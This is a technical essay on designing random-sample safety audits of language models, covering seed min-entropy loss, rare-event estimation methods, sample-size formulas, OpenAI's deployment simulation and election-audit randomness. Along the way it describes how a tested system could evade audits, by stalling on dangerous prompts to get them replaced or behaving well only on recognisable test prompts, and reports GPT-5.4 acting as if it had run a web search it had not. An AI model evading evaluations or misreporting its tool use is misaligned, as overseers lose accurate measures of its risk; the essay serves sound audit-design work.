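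A test program might draw two candidates for every place on the list and let the adversary choose which to keep. If the adversary is trying to keep dangerous prompts out, one gets in only when both candidates are dangerous, which happens with probability p^2, or 10^-6. The expected number of dangerous prompts in the test falls from 10 to 0.01, and the test misses the dangerous set 99 per cent of the time. The adversary has one bit of choice per prompt, or 10,000 bits in total, but the min-entropy lost is far smaller because each safe seed becomes only 1 + p times as likely as before. The loss is 0.0014 bits per prompt and 14.4 bits over the test.

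An adversary with ten bits of choice over one global seed gains much less, because choosing the best of 1,024 complete tests raises the probability of a miss only to about 4.5 per cent.

| What the adversary may choose | Bits of choice | Expected dangerous prompts | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| One of two candidates at ten places | 10 | 9.99 | 0.0046% |
| One of 1,024 complete tests | 10 | 1.6 | 4.5% |
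| One of two candidates at every place | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The miss probability in the third row understates the adversary's effect. The chosen test usually still contains a dangerous prompt, but it contains 1.6 on average instead of 10, so the measured failure rate is about a sixth of the true one.

Drawing one seed for the whole test is safer than giving every prompt its own randomness, provided that everything else is fixed beforehand, the whole list of prompts is computed from the seed, and no choices are allowed afterwards. Each bit of control over a global seed does help an adversary more than a bit of control over a single prompt's randomness, since ten choices at ten separate prompts achieve almost nothing. But a flaw in a procedure that runs once per prompt will usually recur at every prompt, which gives the adversary thousands of choices.

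Test programs can break this rule by accident. Many programs skip a prompt if the system times out, and some then draw a replacement. A system that recognises a dangerous prompt and stalls has the free choice in the last row of the table. If the program keeps drawing replacements until the system answers, no dangerous prompt will count. A reviewer who discards sampled prompts as unclear or badly written has the same power. The auditor can remove this power by keeping every sampled prompt in the test and scoring a time-out as a failure.

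Some tests need fresh randomness while they run, for instance when a simulated user decides how to continue a conversation. The auditor should then add up the min-entropy losses over the whole test. Keeping the total under ten bits for 10,000 prompts allows an average loss of only 0.001 bits per prompt, which is a very strict requirement for any source that an adversary can influence.

### Oversampling rare failures

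Even with a perfect seed, a plain test of 10,000 draws misses a dangerous set with a base rate of 10^-6 99 per cent of the time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a failure with probability μ occurs on average once per 1/μ ordinary runs. Researchers therefore use methods that sample more often where failures are likely and then correct for the extra sampling.

In importance sampling, the auditor draws prompts from a different distribution q, which favours suspicious prompts, and weights each result by the prompt's honest probability divided by its probability under q:

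estimate = (1/n) · sum over i of [ p(x_i) / q(x_i) ] · f(x_i).

Here p(x) is the honest probability of prompt x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The weights cancel the oversampling, so the estimate is right on average.

Say a screening tool flags 1,000 of the million prompts as suspicious, including the one dangerous prompt, and the auditor takes half of the draws from the flagged prompts. The dangerous prompt then has probability 1/2,000 in each draw. It comes up five times on average in 10,000 draws, and each appearance has weight 0.002, so the average estimate is 10^-6, the correct value.

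The bound for averages applies to this estimate because the estimate is a nonnegative function of the seed. If the seed has lost k bits of min-entropy, the estimate's average can therefore rise at most 2^k-fold. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds c times the true value with probability at most 2^k / c.

If the estimate is zero with nominal probability z, an adversary can make it zero every time by removing log2(1/z) bits of min-entropy from the seed. In the example, plain sampling gives z = 0.99, so removing 0.014 bits is enough. Oversampling lowers z to 0.0067 and raises the requirement to 7.2 bits, which makes the test considerably more robust. This gain disappears if the screening tool misses the dangerous prompt. The auditor then draws the prompt about half as often as in a plain test, an adversary can keep it out by removing 0.007 bits, and a single chance draw produces an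 estimate 200 times too high.

An auditor who also knows the standard deviation σ of the estimate under an honest seed can set a lower limit on the average estimate. By the square-root bound of Dodis and Yu, a loss of k bits of min-entropy can lower the average by at most √(2^k) · σ. For a loss of ten bits, the limit is above zero, and therefore useful, only if σ is below about 3 per cent of the true value. In the example, σ is 45 per cent of the true value, so the limit is useful only up to a loss of about 2.3 bits.

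Splitting takes a different route to rare failures. It needs a score that measures how close a case is to failing, and it uses this score to divide the way to failure into levels:

P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level).

The program draws a population of cases. It then keeps the highest-scoring tenth and refills the population with varied copies of the survivors, repeating these two steps until the population reaches the failures. If each level has a conditional probability of 0.1, a failure of probability 10^-6 takes six levels. The copies usually come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that changes a case in small random steps and rejects some of them so that the cases keep the right distribution.

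*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares how many runs direct sampling and splitting need to estimate a probability of 10^-5 to within 10 per cent. Direct sampling needs about ten million, and splitting about a hundred thousand, with 20,000 per level. But splitting makes many more random decisions, since each level needs fresh random numbers. If an adversary can remove one bit of min-entropy at each of six levels, the total loss is six bits, and the average of an otherwise unbiased estimate can rise 64-fold.

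### Estimates of rare failures over random prompts

Since 2025, several groups have applied these methods to language models. The formulas and error figures behind their guarantees assume that the draws follow the stated distributions and that no adversary can influence the seed. The methods rely on different draws, so what an auditor would have to protect depends on the method.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a benchmark by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton that much of this work builds on. The task is to estimate how often a small transformer with one, two or four layers ranks a chosen token as the most likely next one when its input tokens are drawn independently at random. The true probabilities lie between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and each method may run the model about 65,000 times. ARC found that importance sampling over inputs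 worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. The importance samplers need draws that actually follow the shifted input distribution, and one of them makes these draws with a Markov chain.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) judge importance sampling less favourably on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that triggered the token and returned an estimate of zero. ARC had fitted a correction to each method's estimates before scoring them, and Parulekar and Liu object that the correction requires the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. If a method often returns zero with an honest seed, an adversary needs very little control over the seed to make it return zero.

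Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the model's activations. It relies on sampled inputs to fit a distribution of activations, and on the random steps of a Markov chain to explore that distribution. They tested it only on the benchmark's small models, and they describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. They list errors in the fitted distribution, chains that are too short, and activations that no real text would produce as limitations, but they don't list a flawed random source.

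In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use the method closest to a seed and a public generator. They draw one vector of Gaussian random numbers and turn it into a complete prompt with a fixed function. The tested model always picks its most likely next token, so the vector determines the result. They then use splitting to estimate how often the model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

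These estimates depend on the initial Gaussian draws, the Markov chain that perturbs the vectors, and the random matrices in the function that maps vectors to prompts. The researchers draw the matrices first, once, and then keep them fixed. Someone who could try several sets of matrices and keep one would be choosing the distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use. An auditor would have to fix the matrices, and the language model used to build the function, before anyone could see how they affect the result.

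Wang and colleagues estimate how often users will get a model to violate its safety policy when a small fraction of them are attackers. They score cases using the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, which classifies unsafe content. If at least one user in a thousand is an attacker, their estimates differ from reference values by 2.6 per cent on average. The reference values are uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the agreement is less precise than it sounds.

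Their guarantee covers only overestimates. It assumes that, at every level, the estimated conditional probability is on average no higher than the true one, given everything that happened before. Under that assumption, the running estimate ever exceeds c times the true value with probability at most 1/c. If the seed for the whole run has lost k bits of min-entropy, the general bound raises this limit to 2^k / c. The guarantee doesn't limit underestimates, even without tampering, so it gives no protection against an adversary who wants a clean result.

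### Estimates for a fixed prompt

A model that picks its words at random can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

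Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities by altering the model's activations so that it complies more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can estimate probabilities of about 10^-4 with 500 samples, and they match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and assumes that nobody has tampered with the draws from the altered model. They mention in their limitations section that a misaligned system might produce harm that the automated judge does not detect, but they do not discuss such tampering.

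They also found that small changes of wording can greatly change the estimated probability of harm. A language model wrote 25 ordinary rewrites of each request. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10^-12 for the original to 1.5 × 10^-3 for the worst rewrite. Someone who can choose between the original and its 25 rewrites for each test prompt has up to 4.7 bits of choice per prompt. This is the damaging kind of influence in the last row of the table, and it requires no access to the seed.

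*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from physics that does not need an altered model. The program starts many answers at once and pauses at set points to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then resamples within each group, so that promising groups receive more continuations, and adjusts the weights to preserve each group's total probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any grouping rule. The proof relies on honest random draws, both for new tokens and for choosing which unfinished answers to copy or drop.

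For one prompt to a small story-writing model, more than a million direct samples gave an estimated probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 for a toxic story. One version of the new method, using 14,336 samples per run, averaged 1.29 × 10^-5 over 40 random seeds, but its estimates varied widely between runs, and 2.9 per cent of the runs returned zero.

The share of runs that return zero shows roughly how much min-entropy an adversary would have to remove from the seed to hide the failure. That share was 2.9 per cent, so confining the seed to those runs would remove log2(1/0.029), or 5.1 bits. With the same number of direct samples, 84 per cent of runs would contain no toxic story, and hiding the failure would take only 0.26 bits. When Liu and colleagues grouped the unfinished answers at random, 91 per cent of runs returned zero, which reduces the figure to 0.13 bits. A good rare-event method therefore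 makes a failure harder to hide, but removing 5.1 bits is still equivalent to choosing among only about 34 seeds.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chains over complete answers. Each step cuts an answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias towards the rare property. A reweighting formula then removes the bias. Their example is an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with very hard-to-read text as the rare property. Using about 400 million generated tokens for each method, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than with direct sampling.

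Dorman and colleagues obtain confidence intervals by resampling whole chains, so the intervals rely on the chains being independent and on the steps within each chain being free of tampering. If an adversary pushed all the chains in the same direction, the estimate would shift but the interval would stay narrow.

### Forecasts from the worst prompts in a sample

Another approach extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt elicits the unwanted behaviour. They fit a line to the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

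This method relies on an honest draw of the test prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) finds that the forecast can be much too low when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. For all eleven models in the study, the forecast underestimated the probability that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word.

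An adversary could produce such a gap on purpose. In a sample of 900 prompts, about nine come from the riskiest 1 per cent, and these supply most of the ten values used in the forecast. An honest draw misses all of that 1 per cent with probability 0.99^900, or about one in 8,500. An adversary who can remove about 13 bits of min-entropy from the seed can therefore ensure the line is fitted entirely to prompts from the safer 99 per cent.

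## How many prompts must an audit draw to keep its coverage guarantee?

An auditor can make up for lost bits by drawing more prompts, and the price is lower than the factor of 2^k suggests. A coverage guarantee states that the test misses a dangerous set of base rate at least p with probability at most δ. For p = 0.001 and δ = 5 per cent, an honest seed requires 2,995 prompts. After a loss of ten bits the auditor needs 9,923, which is 3.3 times as many and not 1,024 times. (Figures without a source are worked arithmetic here too.)

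### The sample-size formula

"The whole test misses the dangerous set" is an event with nominal probability (1 − p)^n, so the general bound gives

P(miss) ≤ 2^k · (1 − p)^n.

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and taking logarithms gives the number of prompts:

n ≥ ( ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2 ) / ( −ln(1 − p) ) ≈ ( ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2 ) / p.

The approximation errs on the safe side, since it asks for slightly too many prompts.

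Each lost bit of min-entropy adds a fixed number of prompts to the required sample. A lost bit at most doubles the probability that the test misses, and each additional prompt multiplies that probability by 1 − p, where p is the base rate. At p = 0.001, 693 more prompts halve the miss probability, which is enough to offset one lost bit whether the test had 3,000 prompts before or 50,000. For other base rates, offsetting a lost bit takes ln 2 / p, or about 0.69/p, more prompts.

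| Bits lost (k) | Prompts needed for p = 0.001, δ = 0.05 | Multiple of the honest test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 1 |
| 1 | 3,688 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 9,923 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 16,851 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 47,334 | 15.8 |

The running test of 10,000 prompts therefore still meets the 5 per cent limit after a loss of ten bits, but only narrowly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a paper on how often models reproduce memorised text, also gives 2,995 samples for the case in the top row.

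When the seed is fully random, auditors can use what election auditors call the Rule of Three. If they draw enough items to expect three bad ones, they will see at least one with 95 per cent confidence, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, explains the rule for officials who have only a pocket calculator. If the seed has lost k bits of min-entropy, the auditor needs to draw enough prompts to expect 3 + 0.7k dangerous ones to keep the same confidence.

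By the same formula, rarer failures require much larger tests. In the next table, p = 10^-5, and each lost bit adds about 69,000 prompts. The table assumes that it costs 10 cents to run and grade a short chat reply, and 5 dollars for a long task in which the system uses tools.

| Bits lost (k) | Prompts needed for p = 10^-5, δ = 0.05 | Cost of chat replies | Cost of long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
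| 0 | 299,572 | $30,000 | $1.5 million |
| 10 | 992,716 | $99,000 | $5.0 million |
| 20 | 1,685,860 | $169,000 | $8.4 million |
| 64 | 4,735,692 | $474,000 | $23.7 million |

A large developer could pay for any of the chat tests. For long tasks, losing ten bits of min-entropy turns an expensive audit into one that few auditors could afford. Still, the number of prompts depends more on how rare the failure is than on how many bits are lost. Going from p = 0.001 to p = 10^-5 multiplies that number by 100, while losing 64 bits multiplies it by 16.

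Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, estimate rare failures with fewer runs by learning where a model fails. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems and found that failures cluster. Among the variants of one problem, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method samples such values more often, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate.

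If a shifted distribution gives the dangerous set probability q instead of p, the auditor can put q into the formula, and each lost bit then requires only 0.69/q more prompts. But the method learns from the failures it finds, so a round of sampling that finds none leaves the distribution unchanged. An adversary who can keep failures out of the early rounds therefore keeps the auditor from learning where to look, and the auditor has to count the bits lost in those rounds as well.

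### Distinct prompts, separate categories and many dangerous sets

The formula assumes that the list may contain repeats. Suppose instead that the test draws n distinct prompts from a pool of M, of which b are dangerous. Aslam and colleagues prove that the nominal miss probability is then at most (1 − n/M)^b, and they recommend a slightly sharper sample size that is never too small. With k bits lost, δ becomes δ/2^k in their formula:

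n = ( M − (b − 1)/2 ) · ( 1 − (δ/2^k)^(1/b) ).

Drawing without repeats makes little difference in the pool of a million prompts, where a loss of ten bits requires 9,874 distinct prompts instead of 9,923 draws with repeats allowed. The difference is larger in a small pool. With ten dangerous prompts among 10,000, the base rate is still 0.001, but the auditor needs about 2,600 distinct prompts if no bits are lost, 6,300 if 10 are lost, 8,100 if 20 are lost and 9,900 if 64 are lost. Each further bit adds fewer prompts than the one before. A test of 9,991 distinct prompts must include a dangerous one regardless of any control over the seed, because only 9,990 prompts in the pool are safe.

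Many audits divide the pool into categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and draw from each separately. If every category gets its proportional share of the draws, the nominal miss probability for the whole pool is never above (1 − p)^n, so the overall guarantee needs no extra prompts. A guarantee for each category takes more prompts. An adversary who knows that the dangerous prompts are all in the weapons category can use all ten bits there. With ten categories and a base rate of 0.001 within the affected one, each category therefore needs the full 9,923 prompts, or 99,230 altogether. A total of 36,880 is enough only if the categories have separate seeds and the auditor can show that none of them has lost more than one bit.

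So far the guarantee has concerned one dangerous set, unknown to the auditor but fixed. An auditor may want to be 95 per cent sure that the test misses none of N possible dangerous sets. By the union bound, the probability of missing at least one of them is at most N · 2^k · (1 − p)^n, which gives

n ≈ ( ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2 + ln N ) / p.

Covering all thousand blocks in the earlier example, each with a base rate of 0.001, adds about 6,900 prompts, almost the same as the ten-bit leak does. An adversary who reads the seed can succeed only if the test has missed at least one of the N sets, so the auditor needs to add prompts only for the leak or for the number of sets, whichever takes fewer. The auditor must still add the full number of prompts for any seed bits the adversary can choose.

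The list of possible sets must be complete, and it can easily become too long. If the adversary may choose any 1,000 prompts out of the million, ln N is about 7,900 and the formula gives 7.9 million draws, several times the size of the pool. A better calculation would not make a test of ordinary size sufficient, because an adversary who has read the list of drawn prompts can put the failures on other prompts.

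A similar logarithm appears in work on streaming data. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) considers an adversary who feeds items to a sampler, watches which ones it keeps, and tries to make the sample unrepresentative. For data fixed in advance, the necessary sample size depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how finely the sets of interest can divide the data. The VC dimension can be very small even when there are very many sets. The paper shows that replacing the VC dimension with the logarithm of the number of sets in the sample-size formula gives a large enough sample against this adversary.

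The change is necessary in at least some cases. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) restates an attack on sets of VC dimension one that leaves the sample with exactly the smallest items in the stream. An auditor who lets a developer add prompts to the pool during the draw is in a similar position, so simple-looking sets don't guarantee that a small sample will suffice.

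### What the guarantee assumes

The dangerous set must be fixed before the draw, or depend only on a leak that the auditor has counted in k. A system that recognises test prompts by their style can break this premise without reading any of the seed. It behaves well on those prompts and fails on similar ones in real use, so the auditor is sampling from the wrong set, and drawing more prompts of the same kind doesn't help.

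The k bits must also apply to the seed as a whole, so that k stays fixed as the test gets longer. If the adversary can influence each prompt separately, k grows with n, and a longer test may be no safer.

Some interference is easier to handle by counting prompts than bits. Aslam and colleagues discuss elections in which the losing candidate may choose some of the precincts to audit. They calculate the random sample as if auditing the chosen precincts had found nothing, because the candidate might pick only clean ones. An auditor can treat prompts chosen by the developer the same way. If the developer picks 500 of the 10,000 prompts and doesn't influence the rest, the auditor sets n = 9,500 and k = 0. Counting the bits needed to fix 500 prompts would give a loss of about 10,000 bits and no guarantee.

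Someone has to run every drawn prompt and grade the answer honestly. Aslam and colleagues assume the check is always correct, but note that machine counts and hand recounts in New Hampshire typically differed by 0.5 to 1.0 per cent, so fraud of that size might pass as noise. If the grader catches each failure with probability r, independently of the others, the auditor should replace p with r · p. At r = 0.8 and ten lost bits, the test grows from 9,923 to about 12,400 prompts. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, r is zero for that kind and no sample is large enough to detect it.

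### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest sampled safety tests published that year. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and delete everything after each drawn message. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools, and the share of bad replies is used to forecast the rate after release.

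The forecast for GPT-5.4 Thinking was based on about 200,000 conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. After the release, the forecast was compared with about 700,000 conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The design supports the premise that the system does not recognise the test. GPT-5.2 judged 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests to be from an evaluation. It judged the same of 5.4 per cent of transcripts from real traffic and 5.1 per cent from simulated traffic, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

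Across three releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change for 84 per cent of the behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues also state a coverage guarantee for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. They assume that there are at most ten new kinds, and that their audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. They allow a total error of 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent for each kind by the union bound. The smallest rate they can cover is then 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. They found no new kind in the GPT-5.4 traffic.

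The next table shows how these limits would change if the draw had lost a hypothetical ten or twenty bits. Apart from the published 2.86, every figure is calculated here and is not a finding by OpenAI. The first two rows come from solving the sample-size formula for p, which gives p ≈ (ln 20 + k · ln 2)/n. The last row comes from dividing the permitted 0.5 per cent by 2^k and solving the binomial formula of Williams and colleagues again.

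| Smallest rate covered, per 100,000 replies | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 conversations, one appearance is enough | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| 700,000 conversations, one appearance is enough | 0.43 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 700,000 conversations, ten appearances, ten new kinds | 2.86 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

The top row is the relevant one for a release decision, because the 700,000 conversations did not exist until users had the model. OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The row's first entry, about one in 67,000, is three times that limit. At the limit, 200,000 honest draws would contain one case on average, and the probability that they contain none is 37 per cent.

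All 20 tracked behaviours occurred in the GPT-5.4 traffic at rates above 1.5 per 100,000. After a loss of ten bits, three of them would fall below the limit of 5.0: self-harm, extremism and signs that the model thought it was being tested. After a loss of twenty bits, five would fall below the limit. The guarantee in the last row weakens less, since its figure only doubles over twenty bits. The test already requires ten appearances of every new kind, which makes it so cautious that the extra allowance for lost bits is proportionally small.

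These rates apply only to the traffic that Williams and colleagues could sample. Their pool excluded business customers, programmers who use the API or the coding tool Codex, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. A dangerous set made up of such conversations has a base rate of zero in the pool, so no sample size would cover it.

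Imperfect simulation weakened this test more than losing twenty bits of min-entropy would have. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate of this behaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Losing twenty bits raises the smallest rate covered only 5.6-fold. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main one.

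The two weaknesses can also combine. If the behaviour occurs in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, a test of 200,000 replies contains three or four cases on average, and a fair random draw contains none about 3 per cent of the time. An adversary who could predict which conversations trigger the behaviour and choose among 1,024 samples would almost certainly find a sample with no cases.

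## Is a short seed enough to choose a long test?

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that a test from a uniform seed misses any given dangerous set about as often as separate honest draws would. This is reasonable if whoever fixed the dangerous set paid no attention to the generator. But an adversary who knows the generator can look for exceptions and place the system's failures on prompts that few of the possible tests contain. The attack requires neither control over the seed nor a leak, and it works only if the seed is short. (Figures without a source are worked arithmetic, as before.)

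### Placing failures where few tests look

Suppose the running example had a seed of 9 bits instead of 128. The generator could produce only 512 different tests. Together they would contain 5.12 million draws from the pool of a million prompts, leaving about 6,000 prompts that appear in no test. A developer could list these prompts in advance, and a system that fails only on 1,000 of them would pass every test the auditor could run, even if the seed is uniform and secret.

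With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible tests, which together include every prompt. The developer can still pick any 690 of these tests and place the failures on the thousand or so prompts that none of the 690 includes. The miss probability is then about 1.06 per cent, roughly 230 times the nominal 0.0045 per cent.

To bound such attacks in general, let the adversary choose among N candidate dangerous sets, each with miss probability μ under honest draws. Assume again that the generator mixes well, so that the test from each seed misses a given set independently with probability μ. The share of seeds that miss the set is then an average of 2^m independent yes-or-no results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, this share exceeds μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−2 · 2^m · t²). The union bound multiplies this by N to cover all the candidates, and the product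 falls to 1 at

t = √( ln N / (2 · 2^m) ).

For a million candidate sets, the worst miss probability therefore exceeds the nominal one by roughly 1 percentage point if m = 16 and by 0.004 points if m = 32, since the excess halves with every two extra bits.

This formula ignores μ, so it is nearly accurate for events with probability near one half but overstates the excess for rare ones. In the running example with a 16-bit seed, the test misses an average dangerous set under about three of the 65,536 seeds. Out of a million such sets, the one missed most often is missed under about 14 seeds, or 0.021 per cent. An adversary who may choose any 1,000 prompts from the pool has far more candidate sets, with ln N about 7,900. For this adversary, a sharper bound that includes μ limits the miss probability to about 2.3 per cent with a 16-bit seed and 0.0059 per cent with a 32-bit seed. A 32-bit seed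 therefore prevents most of this attack, even if the adversary has unlimited computing time.

Publishing the pool and the generator before drawing the seed gives the adversary everything this attack needs. Yet this is the usual advice, and *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a blog post from Educated Guesswork, also gives it. A longer seed solves the problem and still allows early publication.

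### Most samples can never occur

Stark and Ottoboni (2018), in *Random Sampling*, have a broader worry about short seeds, which is that a generator can't produce more distinct samples than it has internal states. A generator with a 32-bit state can produce at most 42 per cent of the possible samples of 10 items out of 50. With a 128-bit state, it can produce at most 0.03 per cent of the samples of 25 out of 500. Some statistic must therefore have a large bias.

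The running test has 10^60,000 possible lists but only 3.4 × 10^38 seeds, so it can produce almost none of them. This matters little to an auditor, who needs the generator to be accurate only for events such as missing one of N dangerous sets, and the square-root formula covers those. The event with the largest bias is "this list is one of those the generator can produce", which has probability 1 under the generator and almost 0 under honest draws, but no safety question depends on it. Stark and Ottoboni searched for a statistic with a consistent bias that would show up in about 100,000 repetitions of a draw with the Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python and R. They had not found one, although they are sure that biased statistics exist.

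They also describe a flaw that a longer seed does not fix. Some programs pick an item by multiplying a random fraction by the size of the pool and rounding down, which favours some items. In an extreme case, with a range of 1.7 billion numbers, R returned about 40 per cent even numbers and 60 per cent odd. For a pool of a million and 32-bit fractions, the most likely prompt is only 0.05 per cent more likely to be picked than the least likely, by their formula.

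### Random number tables in election audits

The short-seed attack first came up in election auditing. Auditors recount the paper ballots in a random sample of precincts, and an attacker who has altered the count in a few precincts hopes that the sample misses all of them. *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (Rescorla, 2009) describes auditors who pick a random starting point in a printed table of random digits, such as the RAND Corporation's *A Million Random Digits*, and read forward. A table with 200,000 entries has 200,000 starting points, so the seed has 17.6 bits, however many precincts the auditors read off.

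Rescorla simulated an election with 1,000 precincts in which an attacker alters 10. The attacker knows the table but not the starting point, and picks the 10 at random from the 20 precincts whose numbers occur least often. For each simulated table, Rescorla counted the starting points from which the auditors would catch the attack, and he averaged the results over 5 to 25 tables.

| Intended chance of detection | Precincts needed with honest draws | Precincts needed under attack |
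|---|---|---|
| 80% | 148 | 190 |
| 90% | 205 | 270 |
| 95% | 258 | 340 |
| 99% | 368 | 540 |

Auditors who don't allow for the attack and recount 148 precincts detect it 71.4 per cent of the time instead of 80. If they aim for a 99 per cent detection rate, the attacker's chance of escaping is about four times what they intended. Rescorla calls the advantage modest and says it is probably not enough to decide whether an attack succeeds, but is worth taking for anyone who is going to attack anyway.

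He gives two causes. The first is that, by chance, some precinct numbers appear in the table less often than others. Each number appears 200 times on average, but the ten rarest appear only about 162 times each. By a rough calculation, this alone would raise the 148 precincts to about 180 and the 368 to about 430.

The second cause, which presumably accounts for most of the rest, is clustering. Because the auditors read entries in sequence, the order of the table matters. Rescorla illustrates this with two tables of 100 digits, each containing every digit ten times. Suppose the attacker has altered precincts 0 and 1, and the auditors read five digits in a row. If the zeros and ones alternate at intervals of five, the auditors catch the attack from every starting point. If the zeros and ones are all in one block, the auditors catch it from only 24 of the 100 starting points, because a reading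 inside the block hits the altered precincts several times and most other readings miss them.

Cryptographic generators avoid most of this. They stretch a seed into output that nobody with realistic computing power can tell from random bits, and the lists from two different seeds do not overlap the way two readings of one table do. In Rescorla's simulations, generators came close to the intended 99 per cent detection with seeds of modest size. This is consistent with the square-root argument. With 200,000 seeds and a generator that mixes well, an attacker who makes the best possible choice of ten precincts escapes detection at most about 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 4 per cent in Rescorla's attack on the table.

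Rescorla had no good algorithm for choosing the targets and calls his attack a heuristic, so a cleverer attacker might do better. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Election Audits with Low-Entropy Randomness* (Heninger, 2010) examines how hard it is to compute the best choice. Each precinct has a set of seeds that lead the auditors to it, and the attacker wants ten precincts whose sets have the smallest possible union. This is the minimum k-union problem, which has no known efficient exact solution in general. That gives an auditor little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't need the best ten precincts. In the attack on the 16-bit seed above, the developer simply generates 690 tests and avoids their prompts, without any optimisation.

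### Dice or a computer

In *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (2006), Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill proposed choosing precincts with ten-sided dice instead of a computer. Auditors roll one die for each digit of a precinct's number and repeat this for every precinct in the sample. Observers can follow the procedure without trusting any software. Cordero reports that some officials feared an association with gambling, and that he and his colleagues had to choose simpler methods over technically superior ones because of public perception.

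*In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, objects that watching a roll does not prove it was fair. A dishonest official could swap a die or put glue on one side. If one die never shows a number below five, a precinct whose number has only digits below five can never enter the sample. With four-digit numbers, that makes 625 of the 10,000 possible numbers safe for fraud, even if the attacker does not know which digit the faulty die will decide. The die loses one bit per roll, and the loss grows with the sample because the officials roll it again for every precinct.

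A physical draw can also be biased without any fraud. Hall (2008), in *On Improving the Uniformity of Randomness with Alameda County's Random Selection Process*, examined how the Californian county selected precincts by drawing numbered ping-pong balls from a hopper. The order in which officials drew the digits gave 409 of the 1,204 precincts half the others' chance of selection. An attacker who altered 100 of those 409 would have escaped a draw of twelve precincts about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent if the draw had been uniform. Hall does not consider small deviations a disaster, but he warns that redrawing only the digits that lead to an invalid number, which looks like an obvious repair, would have made five precincts 67 times as likely to be selected as most others.

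Calandrino and colleagues would use dice only for the seed. Each participant privately rolls fifty digits, about 166 bits, and brings them in a sealed envelope. A computer combines all the sheets into one seed, and a public generator computes the sample from it, so anyone can check the result. One honest participant is enough, provided that nobody else can read that sheet before handing in their own. They add that even dice that show only three of their ten faces would give a cheater no practical advantage. A sheet rolled with such dice has lost 87 bits, so the general factor of 2^k is too large to be useful, but 79 unpredictable bits remain and a good generator spreads them over the whole sample.

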